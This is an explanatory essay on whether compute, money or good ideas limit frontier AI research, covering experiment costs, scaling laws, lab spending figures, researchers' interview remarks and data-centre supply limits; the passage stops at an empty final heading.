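# Whether money, computing power or good ideas limit AI research

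## What money buys in AI research

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from enormous collections of it. People use them to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. The labs spend billions of dollars a year trying to make each model better than the last, and they can raise more. People in the field disagree about what the extra money achieves. Some think computing power is the main limit on research, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. Others, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, think the main shortage is now of good ideas. A harsher view is that plentiful money makes research worse because nobody has to choose carefully between experiments.

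AI labs turn money into research mainly by spending it on salaries and computing power, known as compute. Researchers measure compute in arithmetic operations or hours of AI chip use, and many labs rent the chips from cloud companies. The dispute over what limits AI research is mostly about research compute, which is used for experiments rather than for the final training of a released model or for serving users.

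### From a proposal to a final training run

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher suspects that a model learns faster if it is trained on easy documents before hard ones. At this stage the idea requires only staff time: a few days to read earlier work and write a program that scores documents for difficulty.

Next comes a small test. The researcher trains two small models on the same text, one in random order and one from easy to hard, and compares their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word). A model with a billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute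 spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, convert operations into dollars like this:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25 percent and $2, the small run takes about 135 chip-hours and costs $270. A model ten times larger that reads ten times as much text costs a hundred times as much.

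Suppose the easy-to-hard model does better. The scoring program also threw out documents it could not rate, many of which were garbage, so the gain may have come from cleaner text and not from the order. To find out, the researcher runs an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component to measure what it contributed. The four versions are ordering with filtering, ordering alone, filtering alone, and neither. Because training starts from random numbers, the researcher repeats each version three times to see how much the results vary by chance. The twelve runs cost about $3,200, a trivial sum. The ablation mostly takes up a week of the researcher's time, and it may well show that the ordering doesn't help.

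If the ordering survives, the researcher has to learn whether it still helps in bigger models, and for this the field relies on scaling laws. A scaling law is an observed regularity: as training compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers can fit on small runs and extend to large ones. A usual form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

where C is compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and b are numbers fitted to the data. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 percent. The researcher trains pairs of models, with and without the new ordering, at one, three and ten billion parameters, and draws a curve through each set. Those six runs cost roughly $60,000, nine-tenths of it at the largest size.

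The horizontal gap between the curves shows how much compute the new method saves. If the method reaches the same loss with 20 percent less compute, any given amount of compute goes 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, times as far. This factor is called a compute multiplier. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same performance with less training compute, and effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and the multipliers researchers have found. Ten separate multipliers of 1.25 would together increase effective compute by a factor of about nine, provided that their gains do not overlap.

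The gap can also shrink as models grow. A method that gives 1.4 at a billion parameters and 1.25 at ten billion may give nothing at the size of a flagship model, and researchers cannot rule this out from cheap runs. They therefore want frontier experiments, which are run at or near the scale of the largest current models. Even a run well short of that scale, with a model of 100 billion parameters reading two trillion tokens, costs about $2.7 million on the same assumptions. Few ideas are tested alone in runs this large. Labs often combine several candidates in one large trial run, partly to check that they work together.

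The last step is the final training run, which produces the model the lab releases, so the money buys a product more than knowledge. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The run would have cost about $130 million at the low ends of those ranges and $1.50 per chip-hour, or about $1.2 billion at the high ends and $3 per chip-hour.

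At those prices, the search easily pays for itself. A multiplier of 1.25 makes a $100 million training run as effective as a $125 million one, so a lab could afford hundreds of failed $60,000 studies for each success that still works at full size.

### Where the money goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users) and about $5 billion on research and development. Final training runs of released models took only about a tenth of that $5 billion.

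The $5 billion figure is uncertain. It adds the $3 billion that OpenAI counted as training to an estimated $2 billion of research compute. Press reports gave only a $1 billion charge for research compute, which was part of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, and a longer period would make the total larger. The underlying documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections.

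Firmer evidence has since come from two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, against 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, are not enough to show whether a follower needs fewer experiments than a leader, as one might expect given that it can copy what already works. Of the two followers, only MiniMax fits that expectation.

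Besides research compute in the strict sense, the remaining 77 to 90 percent includes generating synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models, and training models that the company never released. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

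Compute for research and compute for final training can move in opposite directions, so the final run alone can be a misleading guide to a company's spending. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but probably more to develop it overall, as the company's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

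Compute also outweighs salaries. Epoch AI has broken down total expenses at three companies, using listing documents for MiniMax and Z.ai and press reports for Anthropic:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
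| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |

MiniMax spent about three dollars on research and development compute for each dollar it paid its staff, and Z.ai spent about two and a half. The staff figures cover all employees, including salespeople, so the ratio of compute spending to researchers' pay must be higher.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 come from the documents it filed for a stock market listing. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that spending went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The bill then grew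 faster than sales, reaching 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You compares that quarter's bill of nearly $10 billion with $433 million for the whole of 2023.

Anthropic has given a finer breakdown of its compute use for one week. In September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, the company released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it allocates compute. It did so partly because outsiders can verify compute more readily than most other research inputs, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).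 Anthropic estimated that from July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute and AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is a small sample, since the shares can change depending on whether a large training run is under way.

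How labs spend their money doesn't settle which input they are short of. A company's accounts would look the same whether it put most of its budget into compute because each extra chip brings discoveries or because investors' money was easy to get and chips were the obvious thing to buy.

### When an input binds

An input is the binding constraint when adding more of it would raise output, but adding more of the other inputs would do little or nothing.

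If a lab has 200 promising ideas but only enough compute to test 100 of them this quarter, and one tested idea in twenty leads to a usable improvement, it can expect five improvements. Doubling its compute would raise that to ten, whereas another hundred ideas would go untested, so compute is the limit. If the same lab had only 50 ideas, it could expect two or three improvements, and more compute would not help. Fifty more ideas of the same quality would double the yield, so ideas would be the limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives the general rule for researchers and compute: "Each input is only as useful as the other allows."

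Real labs are more complicated, partly because ideas differ in quality. A researcher who can tell in advance which half of the 200 ideas is better will get more than five improvements from the same 100 tests. Researchers call this skill research taste, and it also includes interpreting results well. A lab with good taste benefits from extra ideas even when compute is short, because it has more to choose from.

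Tests also differ enormously in price. A lab may have more than enough compute for $270 runs but only enough for three $2.7 million runs. Its researchers could then lack both ideas worth a small test and compute for a large one in the same week. The claim that "compute is the bottleneck" is therefore incomplete without the scale and the people it applies to.

### Infinite capital as a thought experiment

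Much of the argument about money assumes that the leading labs face no budget limit, and their finances make this more reasonable than it sounds. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At the third quarter's rate of spending, that cash would pay for more than three years of compute. An August 2026 case study by Campbell Hutcheson in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

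But "infinite" is not literally true. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments to buy compute had reached $895.4 billion by November, nearly seven times that cash pile. The company can meet these commitments only if customers keep paying. In the third quarter, $5 billion of short-term compute was enough to turn an operating profit into a loss.

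As a thought experiment, suppose a lab can afford anything it wants to buy. What would still hold its research back? People who start from this assumption make three quite different claims, and they often switch between them.

One view is that computing power still limits AI research. Chip factories and power grids can deliver only so much by a given date, no matter how much a buyer offers, so a lab with enough worthwhile experiments to fill ten times its present capacity remains short of compute. If this is right, money helps only as far as it buys more chips, and labs should have a backlog of good ideas that they lack the compute to test at the scale that matters.

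Another view is that a shortage of ideas limits AI research, so extra money is useless to it. This holds only if money cannot readily buy ideas. A lab with plenty of money and unused capacity for experiments would surely try to hire people with ideas to test, and if that worked, money would still help research by paying their salaries. Those who hold this view have to explain why hiring would fail. Perhaps very few people have such ideas, or perhaps hiring them from rivals only moves the ideas from one lab to another.

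The harshest claim is that extra money leaves a lab with fewer discoveries than it would have made on a smaller budget. This does not follow from the view that research is limited by ideas. If the earlier lab with 50 ideas and 100 places were given 200 places, it would waste the extra money but still get its two or three improvements, because it could leave the new chips idle.

More compute makes research worse only if it changes how people behave. Researchers might stop running ablations, or test everything at once and misread the results, so that one tested idea in forty leads to an improvement instead of one in twenty. This could happen even in a lab that is short of compute. A lab with 200 ideas and enough compute to test 100 of them would expect five improvements at the higher rate. With enough compute to test 150, but at the lower rate, it would expect fewer than four. It is therefore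 consistent to believe that labs need more compute and that they use it badly when they get it. Showing that abundant compute does harm would require evidence that the same researchers choose or interpret experiments less well when they have plenty of it, which can't be learned by counting unused chips or missing ideas.

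## The argument that compute is the binding constraint

People who think compute limits AI research usually argue along these lines:

1. Labs have more plausible ideas than they can test.
2. Nobody can tell by thought alone which of the ideas will work.
3. Small tests often mislead about large models, so labs need expensive ones.
4. Progress therefore follows research compute.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the extra tests that new compute allows are about as likely to succeed as the ones a lab already runs. The lab must also have people free to set up and interpret the extra tests.

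### From raw power to the bitter lesson

The argument dates from 1976, when the roboticist Hans Moravec, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, blamed AI's disappointing progress on computers that were about a million times too weak. By one of his estimates, the human visual system does the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, a computer that many AI groups used, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match human sight.

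Moravec thought the shortage of computing power distorted research as well as holding back finished programs. Researchers spent their time looking for shortcuts that would run on weak machines, even where they had no evidence that any existed. On faster computers they could run rival schemes, compare the results and improve on them. He compared this to flight, where engineers could best refine their wings after some experience with bad aeroplanes, which they couldn't get without a strong enough engine. He was impatient with colleagues who hoped to find the laws of intelligence by pure thought, but he still thought people would need to make steady improvements and have an occasional insight into part of a problem.

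A reply from the same month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), is apparently by John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy saw no guarantee that the field's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the computing power. He also rejected Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and suggested testing it, since a researcher who has a working method and lacks only speed can run it slowly. By Moravec's estimates, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he could have demonstrated computer vision if he had known how to program it.

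This is a good objection to the claim that the method was ready, but it is weaker against the claim about research, because researchers without a method must try many. At 44 hours per attempt, one computer allows fewer than 200 attempts a year, each on a single picture. McCarthy himself thought the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, drew a similar conclusion from later developments. He argued that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods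 beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps in the short term but later holds back progress.

Sutton's essay compares kinds of method over decades, though people often cite it as if it showed that research compute is the binding constraint. He assumed that more computation would arrive whatever researchers did, so their job was to find methods that could use it. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, but somebody still had to invent versions of them that worked, so his argument is compatible with the view that good ideas are scarce.

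In *Bitter Economics* (2025), Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz goes further than Sutton and concludes that fairly small teams can now turn large amounts of capital into working AI systems. That follows only if the teams already have the right general method. The conclusion may well be true of scaling up a known method, but it doesn't establish what limits the search for new ones.

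### More ideas than tests

Researchers at the labs generally support the first premise. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024, Sholto Douglas, then working on Google's Gemini models, said that many people have long lists of ideas they want to try and that coming up with ideas is not the hard part. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic said much the same of his own team, which studies how models work internally. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, described a spreadsheet of about 300 projects for a research staff of about 500. He and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank all the projects every one to two months.

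A long list of untested ideas is easy to produce, though. One idea about the order of training documents becomes fifty experiments once a researcher also varies the model size, the mix of text and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. People could write down more experiments than any possible amount of compute could run. The premise is therefore meaningful only if the untested ideas are worth the compute needed to test them.

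Many of these ideas are probably worth testing. By the earlier arithmetic, a lab planning a $100 million final run can afford hundreds of failed $60,000 studies for each one that yields a multiplier of 1.25. A $2.7 million test has to succeed about one time in nine to pay for itself, or about one time in ninety if the final run costs $1 billion. So as final runs get more expensive, more ideas become worth testing, and the premise becomes easier to satisfy.

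But ideas that only pass a low bar may add very little. Chen said that some of OpenAI's best researchers come up with huge numbers of ideas, many of them bad, and then produce a phenomenal one. In a lab with researchers like that, the number of untested ideas is a poor guide to how much the lab would gain from testing them.

### What researchers can tell in advance

Most research ideas fail. In a16z's interview *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), Chen and Pachocki described research as trying things that will probably not work and being honest about the results. Douglas said that some ideas fail even though researchers think they should work, and that it is hard to find out why. Bricken compared the field to evolution, in which variations arise and the successful ones survive.

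However, nobody in these interviews believes that a lab would do just as well if it picked its experiments at random instead of thinking about which to run. Douglas said that the really hard part is choosing which ideas to pursue on very imperfect information, and that ruthless prioritisation separates good research from the rest. He thought the Gemini team was short of both compute and taste.

Good judgment about which ideas to test can substitute for a good deal of compute. If the lab with 200 ideas and room for 100 tests could discard the worse half without losing any good ones, it would get ten improvements instead of five, the same as if it had doubled its compute. The second premise is therefore true only in the sense that researchers can't settle whether an idea works by thinking about it. They can still judge to some extent which ideas are promising, so a lab could speed up by choosing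 better.

OpenAI relied largely on human judgement when it chose to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Chen told Core Memory that the company made this bet more than two years earlier, when it was very unpopular because existing training methods were working well. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), he credited the conviction of Pachocki, Sutskever and others, and said that getting the whole company behind the bet took a lot of steering.

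A single success picked out afterwards is weak evidence of foresight, because a lab that tries enough ideas will get some right by luck. Chen told Latent Space that research taste is "a little bit overrated" and that people can develop it by reproducing the results of papers they admire. Later in the conversation, he said that good taste is part of what makes research different from engineering.

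### When small tests mislead

A lab would rarely need more compute for research if it could sort through hundreds of ideas with cheap tests, but Douglas said those tests are not reliable enough. Changes that help small models can hurt large ones, and researchers never know for certain that a trend will hold. Douglas agreed when Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested that behind every smooth published curve were many runs that went flat.

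A worked example shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose that loss follows the usual scaling law, L(C) = E + A × C^(−b), with compute C counted in multiples of a $270 training run. The lab's present method has A = 1 and b = 0.050. A new method has A = 0.97 and b = 0.045, so it starts out better but improves more slowly as models grow. The compute multiplier of the new method then depends on the size of the run:

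| Compute, in multiples of the smallest run | Cost of one run | Compute multiplier of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $270 | 1.84 |
| 10 | $2,700 | 1.46 |
| 100 | $27,000 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | $270,000 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | $2.7 million | 0.73 |

The new method seems to save almost half the compute in the smallest run but wastes about a quarter in the largest. A researcher who looked only at the first row would adopt a method that makes full-size runs less efficient.

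The example also shows why the premise is easy to overstate. The first three rows cost about $30,000 for each method, and they show the advantage shrinking steadily. Anyone who extended the trend would see that the advantage might not last at larger sizes. Chance variation between runs could hide the trend, because at the third size the two methods differ by less than one percent of the loss above the floor. But repeating a $27,000 run a few times would reduce that risk and still cost much less than the $2.7 million test.

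Researchers can learn a lot from small runs when the method stays the same. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. Comparing two methods is harder, because a small error in estimating how fast either one improves with compute can reverse their predicted ranking, and small runs can't rule out a change in the trend at larger scale. Researchers may also reject ideas after small tests that would have worked only in large models.

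So labs do need some large tests, mainly to check the ideas that have survived a series of smaller ones. How much compute this takes depends on how often those ideas fail at full size. Douglas gave no figure, and labs seldom publish their failures. A shortage of large tests would barely slow a lab if nine in ten of the surviving ideas still worked at full size, but it could be the main thing holding the lab back if only one in ten did.

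Douglas also said that the best researchers he had seen were the ones who could try ideas extremely fast at small scale, which is a reason not to focus only on large runs. They need quick feedback, and much of that comes from good software and few meetings.

### Ten times the compute

Patel asked Douglas how much more effective he would be with ten times as many chips for his experiments. Douglas guessed that the Gemini program would be "maybe five times faster". If the speed of research rises as a power of compute, this gives

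speed-up = (increase in compute)^α, so α = log 5 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.7

Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, but with an exponent of 0.5, ten times the compute would make research only about 3.2 times faster. An exponent of 1 would mean that progress rises in proportion to compute, and an exponent of 0 that compute makes no difference. Douglas's guess implies an exponent of about 0.7, at which doubling the compute makes research about 1.6 times faster. This strongly supports the view that compute was the main limit on Gemini in early 2024, though it also implies that each extra chip adds less than the one before.

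A single guess, such as that ten times the compute would make progress five times faster, cannot show where the returns fall off. The same guess would fit a lab whose progress rises in proportion to its compute until it has five times as much, then stops rising because the lab has run out of good ideas. That lab would get the full benefit from its next doubling of compute but nothing from going beyond fivefold. Where the returns fall off matters a great deal for a lab with unlimited money.

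The remark was also offhand, and Douglas was talking about one team at one time. He had worked mostly on making models run efficiently, with some research on training. On the same podcast, Bricken disagreed about his own field. His team at Anthropic wanted to keep hiring engineers, and he called the shortage of them a big bottleneck.

Douglas gave a reason for thinking that a shortage of labour did not limit Gemini. Google had about 180,000 employees, many of them excellent software engineers, and could have moved thousands of them to the program if it had needed more people. But Douglas also said that organising thousands of people around one research program is very hard, which could explain why Google did not move them. A company can be both short of compute and unable to use more staff, so its decision not to add staff does not show which constraint is responsible. Economists' estimates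 of how well researchers and compute can replace each other differ widely.

More tests can also fail to produce more progress because of software bugs. Chen and Pachocki told a16z that bugs can go unnoticed for months and invalidate every experiment run in that time, and that finding one can be a real breakthrough for a research program. Extra compute during those months would have produced more wrong results.

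### Rationing and the queue for chips

Labs ration compute. Chen told Core Memory that researchers try to make backroom deals to get more chips, and that his hardest decisions are telling people that OpenAI "just can't fund" their project at the moment. In June 2026, he told Latent Space that OpenAI was giving large blocks of compute to about three to five bets in each research group, and smaller pools to managers to allocate as they liked.

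However, a queue for chips does not prove that research is short of them, because researchers inside a lab don't pay for the compute they use. Someone who would never spend $60,000 of their own money on an experiment will happily request that much compute if the result might be interesting. Requests will therefore exceed supply however many chips the lab has.

Two labs that each run 100 experiments a quarter and turn away another 100 could gain very different amounts from doubling their compute. If the rejected experiments at one lab would have succeeded as often as the accepted ones, one time in twenty, doubling its compute would bring five more improvements a quarter. If managers at the other lab choose so well that the rejected experiments would have succeeded one time in a thousand, doubling its compute would bring about one more improvement every two and a half years.

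An anonymous reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk commented that each research team at a top lab gets a fixed compute budget and always queues enough experiments to keep its chips busy nearly all the time. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, a team would report busy chips and waiting experiments whether its next idea was brilliant or mediocre.

Teams can also lack compute because managers prefer other work. OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. In 2023 it promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team received far less, through ordinary budgets that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Compute must have seemed very scarce to the team, although OpenAI had the chips and was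 using them for other work.

To find out whether the queue for compute holds back research, a lab could give compute to a random sample of the projects just below its cut-off and see how many succeed. This would be fairly easy for OpenAI because it already ranks projects regularly. No lab appears to have published such a trial, so Chen's testimony establishes that OpenAI turns projects away, but not how much it loses by doing so.

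### Moving compute from customers to research

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, complained in a company video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. A lab that badly needed compute for experiments could take it from its own customers, but OpenAI chose not to restrict image generation. It may have valued keeping customers happy more than the research it lost.

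Anthropic probably did value extra compute less for research than for serving customers, but moving it to research would have meant giving up a lot of revenue. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill went on serving customers, and each of those dollars brought in more than five dollars of revenue on average. If all the rest went to research and development, switching off every product would have raised research compute by half at most. With Douglas's exponent, that increase would have made research about a third faster, but the company would have lost its income. A lab could reject that trade even if it had plenty of good experiments waiting for compute.

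A lab with unlimited money would not need revenue from customers, so it would move chips from serving them to research until it learned almost nothing more from each added chip. Real labs keep serving customers partly because customers pay for the next round of chips.

Labs could also run more experiments and fewer large training runs, as Patel suggested to Douglas. Douglas answered that large runs are partly research, because labs learn things from them that they don't learn from small runs. A team that kept refining its methods at small scale might develop methods that don't work at large scale. Every lab has to guess at the right balance, so the share of compute it gives to experiments doesn't reliably show how much it values them.

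Executives' broader statements about scarcity mostly concern customers. According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, Brockman said at a 2026 conference that there would not be enough compute in the world to meet demand, but he was talking about the number of people using AI agents. He also leads OpenAI's data centre program, which gives him a reason to stress the need for it. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* calls compute the scarcest resource in AI and notes that the company's compute and revenue both grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2025. It also says that revenue pays for more compute, so the two would rise together even if compute were not what limited sales. The comparison provides no evidence about research.

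### Why unlimited money does not become compute at once

The companies measure large amounts of compute in gigawatts, the electrical power that the chips and their cooling need. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to Summify's summary of a 2026 talk by OpenAI's Sachin Katti, a gigawatt of compute is roughly half a million AI chips and costs roughly $70 billion. At that price, the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand in October 2026 would buy less than two gigawatts outright, which is one reason labs rent compute.

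Money can't speed up every step of building and equipping a data centre. An AI chip is a processor with stacks of very fast memory beside it. Three companies make almost all of that memory. Joining it to the processor, a step called advanced packaging, requires specialised production lines. Even if buyers pay more, a manufacturer can't ship more than its existing lines produce until it has built and tested new ones.

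The chips then need a building and a power supply. The local grid may need new lines and transformers before it can carry another gigawatt. Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, spoke of shortages of electricians, plumbers, concrete and copper, according to Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term*. These steps depend on one another, so a lab that pays extra for chips may receive them before it can power them. Casado thought in late 2025 that power had already overtaken chips as the main limit.

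OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Fortune (2025) put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts, when its annual revenue was reportedly about $13 billion. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI aims to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030, which would mean no more than doubling each year. Even with commitments of about a hundred times its annual revenue, the company is planning to expand capacity more slowly than before.

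The investor memo that Kim describes also estimates Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. The figures need some caution because OpenAI was trying to make its rival look small, but they again imply that capacity roughly doubles or triples each year. At that rate, a lab would need two to three years to get the tenfold increase that Patel asked Douglas about.

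Only part of that growth will go to research. According to Summify, Katti expected serving users to account for more than 80 percent of OpenAI's future compute needs. Even so, a fifth of 30 gigawatts would be 6 gigawatts, more than three times OpenAI's total capacity in 2025.

Predictions that physical supply will soon halt the growth of compute have a mixed record. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 600,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, or about fivefold a year. It forecast that this growth would soon slow because of cost, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many processors. OpenAI's yearly tripling is slower than fivefold, although newer chips also do more work per watt. It is still very fast, and it continued for years after the forecast.

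Some of today's shortage comes from labs' earlier decisions. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* quotes Dario Amodei explaining that Anthropic must decide how much compute to buy a year or two before it can be built. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, from a base of $10 billion. If a company with that base orders enough compute for another tenfold rise, to $100 billion, but revenue grows only fivefold, its sales reach only $50 billion. OpenAI's memo calls Anthropic's restraint a "strategic misstep". A lab with unlimited money would not have faced this risk and could have ordered far more two years ago, but a lab that gets unlimited money today can't place that order retroactively.

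A lab with enough money can outbid other users today for chips that already exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute is used outside those labs. It suggests that much of this compute goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running freely available models, and other uses such as recommendation systems and robotics. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 shows that a lab can get a lot of capacity quickly if it is willing to pay. Money can therefore relieve a single rich lab's compute shortage within months, up to a point. But if every leading lab had unlimited money, they would bid against each other for the same chips, and most of the extra money would go into higher prices until the new factories and power lines were ready.

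## The argument that good ideas are the binding constraint

A lab with enough money eventually gets its chips. People who think ideas are the scarce input expect it to then have too little worth running on them. Their argument depends on two claims: that researchers can test the important ideas with modest amounts of compute, and that few people have such ideas, no matter how much a lab offers to pay.

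### What makes an idea good

The earlier suggestion of training a model on easy documents before hard ones is only a proposal, and proposals are very easy to make. To count as a good idea, it has to work, which an ablation can show, and keep working in large models. It also must not have been obvious, because every lab already has the obvious ideas and so can't be short of them.

It is hard to judge afterwards whether an idea was obvious, so the fair test is whether people who could have tried it earlier did so. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever predicted that future breakthroughs will look obvious in hindsight, and gave the central discovery of modern AI as an example. Neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, were old, and so was backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to change each connection to reduce the error. The breakthrough was to see that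 a big network trained this way can do a great many things, and for a long time hardly anyone saw it.

The argument depends on a shortage of good ideas themselves, rather than of execution or research taste. Execution includes writing the code, getting it to run on thousands of chips and finding the bugs. A lab that lacks it can hire engineers, so money would still speed up its research. Research taste helps researchers pick the best of 200 ideas, but it doesn't help much if all 200 are bad.

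### The ages of research and scaling

Sutskever made the best-known case for a shortage of good ideas in November 2025, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He had left OpenAI and was running the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, in which people tinkered and looked for interesting results. He called the period from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which labs could reliably improve a network by making it bigger and using more data and compute. He thought the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

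One of Sutskever's reasons was that the recipe needs ever more text, and the supply of text is finite. Another was that scale had already grown so much. He expected a further hundredfold increase to make a difference, but not to transform everything. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about a fifth. How much that matters depends on how loss relates to what a model can do, and Sutskever had told Patel in 2023 that this link is complicated. After the 2025 interview, he added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

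In his account, the binding constraint changes over time. Researchers in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but could only demonstrate them at a scale too small to convince anyone, so compute was the bottleneck. Compute then grew until it was no longer obvious that anyone needed much more of it to prove an idea. Compute would likewise stop being the bottleneck for the lab with 200 ideas and enough compute for 100 tests if its compute grew eightfold while its list of ideas stayed the same.

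Sutskever also said that there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit", because scaling led everyone to do the same thing. But these companies may have other ideas and choose not to pursue them. Sutskever also said that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest. The similarity of the companies is therefore weak evidence about how many ideas their researchers have.

### Breakthroughs on a few chips

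Sutskever's stronger evidence is the hardware behind past breakthroughs. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* describes the work of that period as running on a few GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards in a University of Toronto lab. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, used no more than 64 chips in any experiment, according to Sutskever. He compared those 64 to about two modern chips.

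The transformer may have needed even less than that. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that training every model in the transformer paper, including the ablations, took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which would cost about $90 at the earlier prices. The training ran on one machine with eight chips, whose combined peak speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's.

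Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that people adopted it after others had validated it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. He also conceded that research needs some compute, that building the very best system takes much more, and that compute becomes a big differentiator when everyone works within the same paradigm. He is therefore making the fairly narrow claim that a lab can discover a new method, and convince itself that the method is right, without having the most chips.

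### How far $3 billion goes

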